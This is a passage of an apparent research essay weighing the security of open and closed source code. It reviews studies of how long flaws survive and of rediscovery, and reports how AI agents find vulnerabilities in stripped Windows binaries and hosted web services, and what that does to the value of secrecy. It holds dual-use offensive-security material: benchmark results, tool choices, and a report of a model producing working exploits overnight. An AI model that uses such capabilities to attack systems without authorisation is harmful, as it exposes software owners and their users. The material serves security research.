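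The same difficulty affects the best-known direct test of Linus's law. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) examined the kernel, the central part of the operating system, in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. It compared how many developers had changed each file of code with whether that file had a known vulnerability. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have one as files changed by fewer.

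That seems to refute the idea that more people make code safer, and Meneely and Williams took it as a sign that too many developers can harm security. But they studied people who write code, while Raymond's "eyeballs" include people who only test and read it. Busy files are also likely to be large and central to the system, and they change often, which gives programmers more chances to make mistakes. Meneely and Williams could also count only known vulnerabilities. A file that many people work on may have more known flaws because more people have noticed them, in which case the result would be partly evidence for Linus's law. The study is a good reason not to treat a large number of contributors as a sign of security, but it provides little evidence about whether more readers would help.

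### How long flaws survive in open code

Lifetimes are a better measure than counts because they depend less on how hard people look for flaws. Researchers can estimate lifetimes in open projects from the published version history, which records who changed each line and when. Alexopoulos and colleagues used these histories to study 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects written mainly in C or C++.

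Their method works backwards from the fix, looking up when somebody last changed each line that the fix removed and each line next to those it added. These lines usually date from several earlier changes, so the method averages the dates of those changes, giving more weight to changes that account for more lines. For example, if three lines date from 2012 and one from 2016, the estimate is 2013.

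The team checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins maintainers and other researchers had already traced. The method overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average, a small error compared with lifetimes of several years. Individual estimates were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of more than two and a half years, so the team reported only averages across at least 20 flaws.

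The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or a little over four years, and half of the flaws lasted more than 1,078 days. The projects differed widely:

| Project | What it does | Average lifetime (days) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser, the basis of Google Chrome | 758 | 2.1 |
| FFmpeg | Processes video and audio | 1,092 | 3.0 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,339 | 3.7 |
| Linux kernel | Core of the operating system | 1,733 | 4.7 |
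| OpenSSL | Encrypts network traffic | 2,602 | 7.1 |
| PHP | Runs programs on web servers | 2,872 | 7.9 |
| Tcpdump | Inspects network traffic | 3,169 | 8.7 |

Heartbleed lasted two years and three months, so it was short-lived by OpenSSL's standards. Four years is also in line with earlier work by Ozment and Schechter, who found a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for flaws in the original code of OpenBSD, an open operating system.

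These figures rule out the strongest version of Linus's law. If publishing code were enough to make flaws easy to find, they would not last for years in some of the world's most important programs. But the figures do not show that closed code does any better. A flaw that survives for four years in public code might have survived for two or eight in private code.

The average lifetime of flaws fixed in a given year also rose, by about 43 days a year. The increase was clear in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server, weaker in four other projects and absent in the remaining four, including Firefox. An average lifetime can rise because people are getting better at finding flaws. Suppose a project fixes ten flaws a year, each one year old. If someone then finds and fixes ten more that are nine years old, the average lifetime of the flaws fixed that year jumps from one year to five, even though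 the program is safer.

Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. If projects were clearing old flaws faster than they added new ones, young flaws should have made up a shrinking share of the total, and the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape. Instead, it kept the same shape and stretched toward longer lifetimes. One hopeful sign they found was that vulnerable code was younger on average than the code around it, and in Chromium the difference was growing. They suggest that some of the oldest code may have matured to the point where few flaws remain.

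The lifetimes fit an exponential distribution well, up to about 5,000 days. Taken at face value, this means that a flaw that has survived for ten years is as likely to turn up next month as one that has survived for a single year. That conflicts with Anderson's model, in which testers find the easy bugs first, so the older flaws should be harder to find. The conflict may not be real, since the sample contains only flaws that somebody found, and no flaw can be older than the code it is in.

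### An earlier wave of automation

The same data covers the spread of fuzzers, an earlier attempt to make flaws easier to find. These programs feed large numbers of unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. Modern fuzzers came into wide use in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to raise the average lifetime of flaws at first, by uncovering many old ones, and then to lower it, by catching new flaws soon after programmers introduced them.

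Neither effect was visible in Linux. Fuzzers are best at finding mistakes in how a program handles memory, but the lifetimes of memory flaws followed much the same trend as those of other flaws. Four of the five longest-lived flaws with known origins in the sample were in Linux, and each had lasted about 5,000 days, or more than 13 years. A fuzzer called syzkaller found two of them in the code that handles USB devices. Researchers had to fuzz that code repeatedly with improved tools, and they found new flaws each time.

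Even so, developers have fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs that syzkaller found. Most bugs that fuzzers find never get a CVE record, often because someone fixes them before the next release, so a study based on CVE records misses much of the benefit. But old flaws kept appearing, because each new tool reached code that earlier tools had not tested properly. That is a reason to be careful about predictions that cheap searching will quickly rid a large program of flaws.

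### Packages

The 11 projects are large and well known, but most open-source code consists of smaller packages, which programmers download from public collections and build into their own software. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, collected 31,267 vulnerability reports on 14,675 packages, dating from 2017 to January 2025. They measured the time between the release of the first vulnerable version and the first fixed one.

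The average lifespan of a flaw ranged from 847 days in Crates, the collection for the Rust language, to 1,473 days in RubyGems, the collection for Ruby. Across all the collections, the average rose over time from 1,056 to 1,956 days. Akhavani and colleagues found that having more contributors did not necessarily shorten these lifespans. Frequent updates did not guarantee short lifespans either. RubyGems packages were among the most frequently updated in the study, but their flaws lasted longest.

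There are two reasons to treat the rise with caution. A flaw cannot be older than the package that contains it, so lifespans tend to grow as a collection ages. Rust's collection, which had the shortest average lifespan, is much younger than Ruby's. The measure also depends on somebody having worked out which versions were vulnerable. If an advisory lists every version before the fix, the flaw appears to date from the package's first release, even if a programmer added it years later.

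Akhavani and colleagues also report that the number of vulnerable packages grew by more than 90% a year while the total number of packages grew by about 25%. They treat this as a sign that security is getting worse, but it is another count and has the usual problems of counts. About one report in seven (4,456 in all) was about a package that attackers had written to do harm, often with a name that resembled a popular one, such as "lodahs" for "lodash". Such packages are a serious danger of letting anyone publish code, but they have nothing to do with whether public code hides fewer accidental flaws.

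### Quick fixes and late announcements

A flaw's lifetime includes both the years before anyone finds it and the time it then takes to fix. Judging by GitHub's figures, the wait for discovery is usually almost all of that lifetime.

Results from other studies of open code are similar but vary more. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 11 days from report to fix for 369 reports on JavaScript packages. It also cites a study of Python packages in which 41% of the flaws were fixed only after they became public, with a median delay of two months from the first report.

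In their own work, they studied a different delay, between the first trace of a flaw on GitHub and its official disclosure. Of 20,951 CVE records with an earlier trace on GitHub, such as a bug report or a code change, 3,228 (15.4%) had one at least a year older than the disclosure. In the 94 of these slow cases that they examined closely, the median time to a patch was only nine days, but the median time to disclosure was 619. The most common reasons were that nobody promptly reported the flaw to the database, that developers misjudged how serious it was, and that no one was actively maintaining the project. In six cases, developers had changed the code long before anyone reported the flaw as a vulnerability, which suggests that they had fixed it silently.

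This selection favors slow cases, so 619 days is not typical. Across all 20,951 records, three quarters of the gaps were 150 days or less. Still, these cases show that the official disclosure date can be far from the date when people learned of a flaw, even for open code. Researchers can correct the date for an open project by reading its public bug reports and code changes. A closed project's owner keeps such records private, so researchers usually have to accept the date the owner gives.

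### The missing figure for closed code

The method of Alexopoulos and colleagues needs a program's version history, so outsiders can't apply it to closed programs such as Windows or Oracle's database. For those, outsiders have little more than the binaries and the owner's security advisories. Even with the full history of 11 open projects, Alexopoulos and colleagues could link only about half of the projects' CVE records to a fix.

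They can still roughly estimate a flaw's age from the oldest version an advisory lists as vulnerable, much as Akhavani and colleagues did for packages. But owners have little reason to test versions they no longer support, so an advisory may omit older versions that are also vulnerable. Suppose a flaw entered a program in 1998, the oldest version still supported came out in 2009, and the owner fixed the flaw in 2018. The flaw lived for 20 years, but the estimate would be nine. The same mistake can happen with open code, but anyone can check that code's history. These estimates are therefore likely to make closed code look better than it is.

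An expert could date a flaw more accurately by examining older binaries one at a time until the flaw disappeared. Before AI, this work was slow and required skill, so it was practical for a few famous flaws but not for thousands.

A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, avoided the problem by measuring how long flaws stayed out of public knowledge after they had been found privately. Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that attack a particular vulnerability, from a private collection of zero-days whose owners knew when they had found each flaw. The collection covered both open and closed programs, and its flaws stayed out of public knowledge for an average of 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a vulnerability, including whether the code was open or closed, that was reliably associated with a long or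 short life, though they suggested that later studies re-examine the question with more data.

This is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison of lifetimes, and it doesn't support the idea that the public quickly finds the flaws that attackers keep secret in open code. If Linus's law had a strong effect, zero-days should have lasted a much shorter time in open programs than in closed ones. But the sample is small and came from one group, which probably chose its targets for their value and kept the flaws it thought would last. The lifetimes are also counted only from when the group found each flaw, and readers of open code may have already removed many others before the group could find them.

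### Which side do attackers reach first?

Sam Ransbotham, a professor at Boston College, studied what happens after a flaw becomes public. He used 400 million alerts logged over two years by intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 client firms of the security company SecureWorks. He matched the alerts to entries in the National Vulnerability Database and classified each affected product by hand as open or closed.

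According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, a 2010 report on the study, attempts to exploit flaws in open-source software came about three days sooner than attempts on closed software and spread about 50% further. Ransbotham gave the reasoning in a later paper, *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* Public code may help defenders before a product's release, when readers can catch flaws early, but once somebody has announced a flaw, attackers can use the same code to learn exactly how it works.

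How much three days matter depends on how fast users install fixes. Suppose attacks start five days after disclosure on an open program and eight days after on a closed one. A firm that patches on day 6 is exposed for one day if the program is open and not at all if it is closed. A firm that patches on day 60 is exposed for 55 days if the program is open and 52 if it is closed.

Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, thought that better analysis would reverse the result. His most persuasive objection is that Microsoft releases many patches together on one day each month. If a release fixes ten flaws, an attacker who wants to break into unpatched machines needs to exploit only one of them. An open project that fixes ten flaws on ten different days gives attackers ten occasions to write an exploit. The timing of the patches, rather than the public code, would then make the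 open flaws look much more heavily attacked.

Aitel also pointed out that a single popular flaw, such as one in the blogging software WordPress, could skew the results of the whole study, and that the analysis left out zero-days. Intrusion detection systems add another bias because they recognise attacks largely by signatures, which describe what known attacks look like. Ransbotham found that attacks came sooner and spread further when a signature was available, and suggested that attackers work backwards from signatures to learn how to exploit the flaw. That may be true, but a system is also more likely to detect an attack when it has a signature for it.

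Ransbotham's result is therefore reasonable evidence that attackers used public code after flaws were disclosed, and weaker evidence of how much it helped them. It doesn't show who finds flaws first. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told LinuxInsider that source code also helps defenders after disclosure, because users of an open program can write a fix themselves, while users of a closed one have to wait for its owner.

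### Openness or staffing?

The differences among open programs, and among closed ones, were larger than the differences between the two groups. The average lifetime of a flaw varied fourfold among open projects, from Chromium to tcpdump. The share of flaws that Microsoft left unpatched ranged from 4% to 66% across its closed products. Before AI, a buyer could tell very little about how quickly a program's flaws would be found and fixed just from knowing that it was open.

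Staffing probably explains some of this. Google employs many people to work on Chromium, which had the shortest lifetimes. OpenSSL had one full-time developer in 2014, and its flaws lasted more than three times as long. Chromium is also younger, which explains part of the gap. But the comparison fits the extended version of Anderson's model, in which the owner's testing is fully effective whether or not the code is public. Both projects had public code, but Chromium also had a rich owner that could pay for more testing.

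These studies don't rule out an effect of openness. If publishing code cut the lifetimes of flaws by a fifth, differences in funding, popularity and age could easily hide it in studies of 11 or 17 programs. The lack of a clear winner is also only weak evidence for Anderson's theorem, since noisy data would give the same result whether or not the theorem was true. A stronger test would compare programs before and after their owners opened or closed the code. The existing studies do count against confident claims that people reading public code makes it safe, or that private code is safe because attackers aren't reading it.

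## How much does hiding the source still protect a program?

Anderson cited an estimate that finding a flaw takes three to five times as much testing without the source code as with it. That factor, λ, largely determines how much a closed program gains from secrecy, and the estimate dates from a time when only trained people could analyse binaries. AI has greatly reduced the effort of analysing binaries, but it has also reduced the effort of reading source code, so λ falls only if AI helps more with binaries. If both kinds of search take a hundredth of the effort they used to, λ stays the same, though attackers will find many more flaws in closed programs.

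### What a compiler removes

A compiler keeps only what the computer needs to run the program. It discards the comments, most of the names, and the definitions that identify a group of bytes as, say, a customer record. It also rearranges the code to make it faster. It may copy a short function into every place that uses it, write out a loop's repetitions one after another, or delete code that never runs, according to *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools that try to recover source code. Many different source texts can produce the same binary, so nobody can work back to the original with certainty.

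Flaws usually remain after compilation. Heartbleed was caused by a missing length check, which was absent from the OpenSSL binary as well as the source. But someone reading the binary must first work out that a certain number is a length and that the bytes being copied belong to a message, both of which are obvious from the names in the source.

Someone without the source code can use a disassembler to translate a program's machine code into assembly language, which has one short line for each instruction. A decompiler goes further and produces an approximation of the source code by working out which instructions form loops and conditions and how values move between them. *VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) describes disassembly as a task that mature tools can handle and decompilation as a problem with no single right answer. When a decompiler can't recover a name or a type, it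 prints a placeholder, so a field that the programmer called "length" may appear only as the four bytes at position 40 of an unnamed object. Widely used decompilers include Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency gives away, and the commercial IDA Pro.

Some owners also publish symbols, which list the names of functions and variables and their locations in the binary. Microsoft does this for much of Windows so that other companies can debug software that runs on it. A binary without these names is called stripped.

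A language model can rewrite a decompiler's output with plausible names and types, so that it reads like ordinary source code. An AI agent, which is a model that runs tools and uses the results to choose its next step, can also carry out much of an expert's routine. It can read a function, identify a possible mistake, trace where the data came from, and run the program under a debugger to check whether the mistake is real.

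### 146 defects in Windows

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (November 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues measured how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in software whose source they cannot see. Their benchmark, DEEPBINARY, uses 12 components of the Windows kernel. Six handle disks and files, three handle requests from programs on the same machine, and three handle network traffic.

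In each campaign, one agent searched one component of the 9 December 2025 version of Windows. It had Ghidra, the symbols, a debugger and two virtual machines with no internet connection. Its task was to find every crash it could cause from an ordinary user's account, with no hint of where to look. In the main comparison, the agent continued until it had produced 3 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For each bug, it had to submit a program that crashed Windows and an explanation of the cause.

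An AI judge then replayed each crash on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. It rejected a report if the explanation did not match the crash, and merged two reports if one minimal fix would stop both. Kim and colleagues corrected 64 of its 1,226 verdicts, and most of the corrections were about how serious a bug was or whether it was a duplicate.

Seven models each searched all 12 components and found 248 bugs, counting a bug once for each model that found it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 56 and xAI's Grok 4.7 found 25, while three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each and a cheap OpenAI model found 4. Kim and colleagues then ran another 120 campaigns with GPT-6 Sol to compare tools. The 204 campaigns took 4,119 hours of agent time and cost about $53,500 in tokens. They found 146 distinct defects that still crashed a Windows version released nine months after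 the one they searched. That is about $370 per surviving defect, not counting the judge or the virtual machines.

Kim and colleagues call these defects zero-days, but a crash that still works after nine months doesn't prove that Microsoft was unaware of it. The company may have known about some of them and put off fixing them, especially the 82 that the judge thought could only crash the machine. Another 43 could expose the contents of memory, and the remaining 21 were of the most serious kinds, which might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. The agents only had to cause crashes, so these ratings describe what each bug might allow rather than attacks that anyone carried out.

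The agents also missed many vulnerabilities. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft fixed 228 that had been present in the same 12 components, but the fixes for only 58 of them blocked a crash from the main comparison. GPT-6 Sol was finding bugs faster when its token budget ran out. It found 43 in the last million tokens per campaign, up from 22 in the million before. Three quarters of all the bugs were in three components that read the contents of disks, so results from one part of Windows are a poor guide to another.

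In many of these misses, the model had read the faulty function but failed to recognize the bug. Each model had opened between 47% and 89% of the functions in which at least one model found a bug. Source code might have helped, though models make similar reasoning mistakes when they have it. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a library that reads data files. The library calculates how much memory it needs by multiplying the number of items by eight bytes. If the number of items is enormous, the result is too large to store and wraps around to a small number, so the library reserves too little memory. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had the source code and looked at the right function, but it overlooked the multiplication by eight and concluded that the code was safe.

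Zheng and colleagues' own system, Veritas, found the flaw in the stripped binary. It first uses conventional program analysis to trace data from the input to the dangerous operation, then has a language model examine the code, and finally runs the program to check the model's conclusion. The result suggests that a better method can make up for missing source code, at least for the one class of memory errors that Veritas handles. However, it isn't a fair test of source against binary, because the two systems worked differently.

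### An estimate from the tool tests

The 120 additional campaigns are the best available evidence on λ. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol different tools and a smaller budget of 2 million tokens per component, then counted the bugs it found across all 12 components.

| Tools | Bugs found | Change from Ghidra with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra with symbols | 70 | – |
| IDA Pro with symbols | 85 | +22% |
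| Binary Ninja (another commercial tool) with symbols | 87 | +24% |
| Ghidra without symbols | 44 | −37% |
| No disassembler | 23 | −67% |

The top three figures are averages of three runs, and the others each come from a single run. The gains from the commercial tools could be due to chance. Without symbols, the agent did worse in the six components that handle disks and files and about as well in the other six. The agent without a disassembler could still view assembly code through its debugger.

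λ measures effort, so the useful question is how much longer the agent had to work for the same number of bugs. With Ghidra and symbols, GPT-6 Sol had found 46 bugs on average when it had used half its budget. Without symbols, it needed the whole budget to find 44. Losing the names therefore roughly doubled the work per bug. Without the disassembler, the whole budget produced 23 bugs, half of what the fully equipped agent had found at its halfway point. If the fully equipped agent found bugs at a steady rate up to then, losing the disassembler made each bug about four times as much work.

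Neither figure measures λ directly, because the agent never had the source code. The symbol test shows how much names help, but source code also includes comments, complete type definitions and the original structure. The disassembler test shows the benefit of a good tool, which attackers can get without the source because Ghidra is free. If source code helps at least as much as a list of names, λ for a stripped disk driver is about 2 or more, and these tests set no upper limit. λ should be lower for Windows itself than for a stripped version of the same code, since attackers already have many of the names.

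A direct test would give the same agent the same set of open-source programs twice, once as source code and once as stripped binaries, and compare how much effort it needs to find each flaw. No published study appears to have done this for software that users install. The closest comparison, by the security company XBOW, covers websites.

### Flaws found in other closed software

The Illinois researchers behind DEEPBINARY had earlier built SLYP, a more specialised system that searches commercial software for a type of flaw specified in advance (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026, *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*). Their main test used 20 components of Windows background services, which run with high privileges and accept requests from ordinary programs. If a service handles two requests at once without keeping them apart, one can free memory that the other is still using. SLYP found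 all 64 functions that the researchers knew had this kind of vulnerability, while the best conventional analysis tool found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

General-purpose coding agents did nearly as well at finding these flaws. With their default settings, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. But with those settings, neither managed to write a program that triggered a flaw, while SLYP did so in 67.5% of cases. The agents became competitive when Lee and colleagues gave them SLYP's tools. The same work uncovered 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows, which have led to 23 CVE records and $203,000 in rewards. These results are firmer evidence of serious flaws than DEEPBINARY's count of crashes, because they don't depend on an AI's estimate of what a bug might be worth.

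In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar abilities in a general model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the model reconstruct plausible source code from stripped binaries. They then gave it the reconstruction and the original binary, and asked it to look for vulnerabilities and check its ideas against the binary where appropriate. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some let attackers shut down servers remotely, and others let them take full control of smartphones or gain higher privileges on desktop computers.

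Carlini and colleagues did not report how many of these flaws they found or their success rate. None of the flaws had a public fix at the time. For two of the findings, they published cryptographic fingerprints so they could later prove what they had known. Their account shows that the search works on several kinds of closed software, but not how much harder it was than searching the source would have been.

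### When the reconstruction is wrong

A reconstruction can look right and still behave differently from the original program. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) tested this on 291 functions from real open-source libraries by compiling the recovered code and running it beside the original on the same inputs. Ghidra's raw output compiled for 75% of the functions and matched the original's behaviour for 74%. When a specialised model called LLM4Decompile rewrote that output, the share that compiled rose to 90%, but the share that matched fell to 62%. Nearly a third of the rewritten functions that compiled therefore behaved incorrectly, compared with almost none of Ghidra's.

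In one example, a function converts a position into coordinates on a grid whose columns are all six units wide except the last, which is narrower. Another AI decompiler used a single variable for both widths. Its version passed all ten tests supplied with the function because none of them reached the last column, but it gave wrong answers on 30 of 100 new inputs.

The errors come from how the tools handle missing information. Ghidra prints an obvious placeholder, while an AI decompiler tends to fill in a likely name, type or check, and a reader cannot tell which parts were filled in. This can remove a vulnerability from the decompiled code. When Liu and colleagues tested LLM4Decompile on 287 functions with disclosed vulnerabilities, it produced code that compiled for 183. In 25 of those, the input that crashed the original function no longer caused a crash. Anyone who searched only the decompiled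 code could miss a flaw that was still in the real program.

Automated searches of AI-decompiled code have also had weak results when they examine one function at a time. Grasso and colleagues trained models to classify such functions as vulnerable or safe, then tested them on a set in which 3% were vulnerable. The best model's macro F1 score, which averages performance on the two groups, was 0.61 out of 1. Labeling every function safe would have scored about 0.49.

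These problems slow an agent down more than they stop it. DEEPBINARY's agents worked mainly from the output of conventional tools, and a reported bug counted only if it crashed the real Windows. Mythos Preview had the original binary as well as its reconstruction. Checking against the real program can expose false alarms in both cases, but it may not reveal a flaw that the reconstruction hides. Models that change less of the decompiled code also make fewer mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' test, a system that made only light edits to Ghidra's output matched the original 69% of the time, and 74% of its output compiled.

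Source code is harder to recover from some programs than from others. Kohli and colleagues ran AI decompilers on 45,000 samples and found that they did worse on a type of machine code common in small devices and on programs that the compiler had heavily optimised. The decompilers did much worse on languages other than C, such as Rust, Go and Fortran. Owners can also deliberately make binaries confusing. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduces a test with 262 binaries of purpose-built programs, which no model can have seen in training, and 44 techniques for frustrating analysis, and reports "persistent challenges" for agents. The test consists of questions about how a program works, so the results don't show how many vulnerabilities these techniques would hide.

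### How far λ has fallen

For C or C++ programs that run on ordinary computers without special protection, λ has probably fallen from between 3 and 5 to somewhere near 2. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and 4 is still possible. The strongest reason to think λ has fallen is that the shortage of skill has eased. Far more people could read source code than could analyse a binary, but the same agent can do both, and a general coding agent found 61 of 64 known flaws in Windows services without special help. An estimate much below 2 is harder to justify because losing the names alone doubled the work in some drivers. λ is probably higher for deliberately obscured programs, languages other than C and the software in small devices, though Mythos Preview's results on smartphones show that such software is still within reach.

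Secrecy would still help modestly if λ were 2. In the earlier example, the owner has done 1,000 units of testing and outsiders have done 2,000. If λ had always been 2, an attacker's success rate would be K/4,000 against the closed program and K/3,000 against the open one. Secrecy would therefore cut the rate by a quarter, compared with half when λ was 4.

A recent fall in λ is worse for the owner. If λ was 4 while outsiders did their testing, the closed program has had only 1,500 units of effective testing. An attacker who now has a λ of 2 succeeds at a rate of K/(2 × 1,500), or K/3,000, the same as for the open program. With those amounts of testing, a fall from 4 to 2 exactly cancels the benefit of secrecy until the owner does more testing.

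### Software that outsiders cannot download

Everything so far applies to shipped software, which attackers can copy and study in private. A hosted service, such as a bank's website or an online calendar, runs on its owner's computers. Outsiders have neither the source nor the binary, so they have nothing to decompile. They can only send requests and watch the replies, and the owner can limit, record and block those requests.

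XBOW, which sells automated security tests of websites, has compared how well AI agents find vulnerabilities with and without source code. Its benchmark uses old versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. The agent attacks a running copy and must prove that each flaw can be exploited. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 40% for the older GPT-5. GPT-5.5 did better without the source than GPT-5 did with it. With the source, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler considered the benchmark no longer useful.

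Better models have made hosted services easier to attack, but λ hasn't necessarily fallen for those services. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 when neither had the source, and 55% fewer when both did. If, for example, the older model missed 20 flaws without the source and 10 with it, a ratio of 2, the newer one would miss about 12 and 4.5, a ratio of about 2.6. The newer model gained more from source code on this benchmark, so hiding the source may have become relatively more valuable.

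Ziegler also found that taking away access to the running site hurt performance more than taking away the source. XBOW has a commercial interest in that result. The benchmark may also understate how much hiding the source protects a program. Its applications are open source, so a model could have been trained on their code or on reports of their flaws, which would not be possible with a bank's private code.

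Keeping the source secret hides only part of a hosted service. The scripts in its web pages and its phone app are on users' devices, where anyone can examine them. Much of the rest may be open-source components, which attackers can read elsewhere. Ziegler notes that some vulnerabilities arise only from how safe code uses a safe component, or from how the owner has configured the site. An attacker may find these by probing the site, without seeing the source.

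The code can also leak, because employees and contractors can read it and an intruder may copy it. In the past, a thief then needed the skill to find flaws in what might be millions of lines. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. A disgruntled employee with access to a comparable model would need little security expertise.

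In the example with a λ of 4, stealing the source quadruples an attacker's success rate, as publishing the code would on the first day. But publication might also attract honest readers who would bring the rate down again, while a secret theft attracts none. The owner can replace a stolen key within hours but would have to rewrite a stolen program, and has no reason to do that without knowing about the theft.

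## Does fixing a flaw take it away from attackers?

Publishing a program's source code immediately makes it easier for attackers to find flaws, but it may also attract honest readers whose reports lead to fixes. Those fixes make up for the help to attackers only if they prevent attacks, which can happen in two ways. Defenders may find and fix the same flaws that attackers have found or soon would, or they may fix so many flaws that attackers have trouble finding others, an effect known as depletion. Anderson's K/t formula builds in both effects. If neither is strong in practice, extra readers can report flaws for years without making a program much safer.

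### A hundred flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker secretly knows ten of them. Defenders, who don't know which ten, find and fix 50. If both sides find the easiest flaws first, those fixes remove all ten of the attacker's flaws. If the two sides search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, about five of the attacker's ten remain unfixed.

| Flaws in the program | Flaws fixed | Attacker's flaws that still work, if both sides find the easiest first | Attacker's flaws that still work, if they search independently |
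|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0 | 9.95 |

One working flaw may be all the attacker needs. If the two sides search independently, the attacker will almost certainly still have at least one unfixed flaw after defenders fix 50, and has a two in three chance of having one after they fix 90. In the program with 10,000 flaws, 50 fixes hardly affect this attacker. Whether flaws are sparse or plentiful therefore matters most when the two sides search differently, because defenders can fix all the flaws if there are few, but have to find the same ones as attackers if there are many. The two sides can also find fewer flaws in common than they would by chance. If the defenders' tools are good at finding one kind of flaw and the attacker's at finding another, all ten of the attacker's flaws may survive.

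### Rescorla's doubts

The best-known case against looking for flaws is Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 paper. Rescorla imagined a researcher who finds a flaw in a popular program and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to a fix, but also tells every attacker about the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But there is a chance p that an attacker finds the flaw too and exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost only if

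p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks would do 100 units of damage and secret ones 25, reporting is worthwhile only if p is above 80%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage than public ones, since few attackers would know of the flaw and heavy use would reveal it. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange with Rescorla, Birger Toedtmann objected that this left out automated, large-scale attacks, which a small group can carry out. If secret attacks would do 300 units of damage and public ones still 100, reporting is worthwhile once p is above 25%.

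Rescorla estimated p, the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw, by checking whether the supply of flaws was being depleted. If people find flaws in random order and the supply isn't shrinking, p is very small. He took flaws from a US government database and counted how many flaws people found each quarter in four operating systems, two open and two closed. None of the four showed a statistically reliable decline in discoveries as it aged. When he grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the code, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates depletion, gave a half-life of about two and a half years, but he could not rule out zero depletion.

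Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people would prefer to suffer the attacks later. If people discount future costs by 3% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if secret exploitation would add at least 12% to the cost of the public attacks. If they discount future costs by 12% a year, it would have to add about 52%.

He limited his argument to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, warned that the data was poor, and did not claim to have proved that finding flaws is useless. He also noted an exception that favors closed code. An owner who can hide a fix inside a regular update may avoid some of the attacks that an announcement causes, whereas an open project generally can't hide its fixes.

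### Depletion in OpenBSD

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, blamed Rescorla's data for the result. The database left out many flaws, and its dates could be wrong by months. Ozment instead dated flaws from the public version history of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. He chose it as a favorable case because its developers took pride in searching for flaws. His first results suggested that the supply of flaws was shrinking, but they came from only 39 flaws.

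In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. They found strong statistical evidence that, over time, people reported fewer flaws in the code that had been there from the start. The decline was slow, since the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years, and it started later and went more slowly than Ozment had first estimated. The original code made up 61% of the system by the end and contained 62% of the flaws reported during the study, so the newer code had about its share of reported flaws even though people had had less time to search it.

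In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

These studies are better evidence than Rescorla's, and they support the view that fixing flaws leaves fewer to find in code that stays the same. The main doubt is about effort, because Ozment had no measure of how hard people were looking. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* found that the rate of discovery depends more on factors outside the software than on its quality. Some of the decline could therefore be due to people losing interest in old code.

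### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Ozment also measured rediscovery directly. Of 182 flaws with a finder credited in Microsoft's security bulletins between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. He checked with the finders, or in their published reports, whether they had worked independently. The figure is probably an underestimate, because the bulletins could show a second discovery only if it came before Microsoft released its patch, usually within three months, and Microsoft may not have credited every finder.

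Ozment suggested reasons why searches overlap. People use similar tools, and the parts of a program that matter for security may be small. When someone discovers a new kind of flaw, others look for more examples of it in popular programs. People also turn to the same new targets. Between August and October 2004, they published 22 flaws in software that processes images.

Two 2017 estimates of how often different people find the same flaw are further apart. The RAND study of a private collection of zero-days estimated that others rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws each year (cited in Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*). *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that between 15% and 20% of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year.

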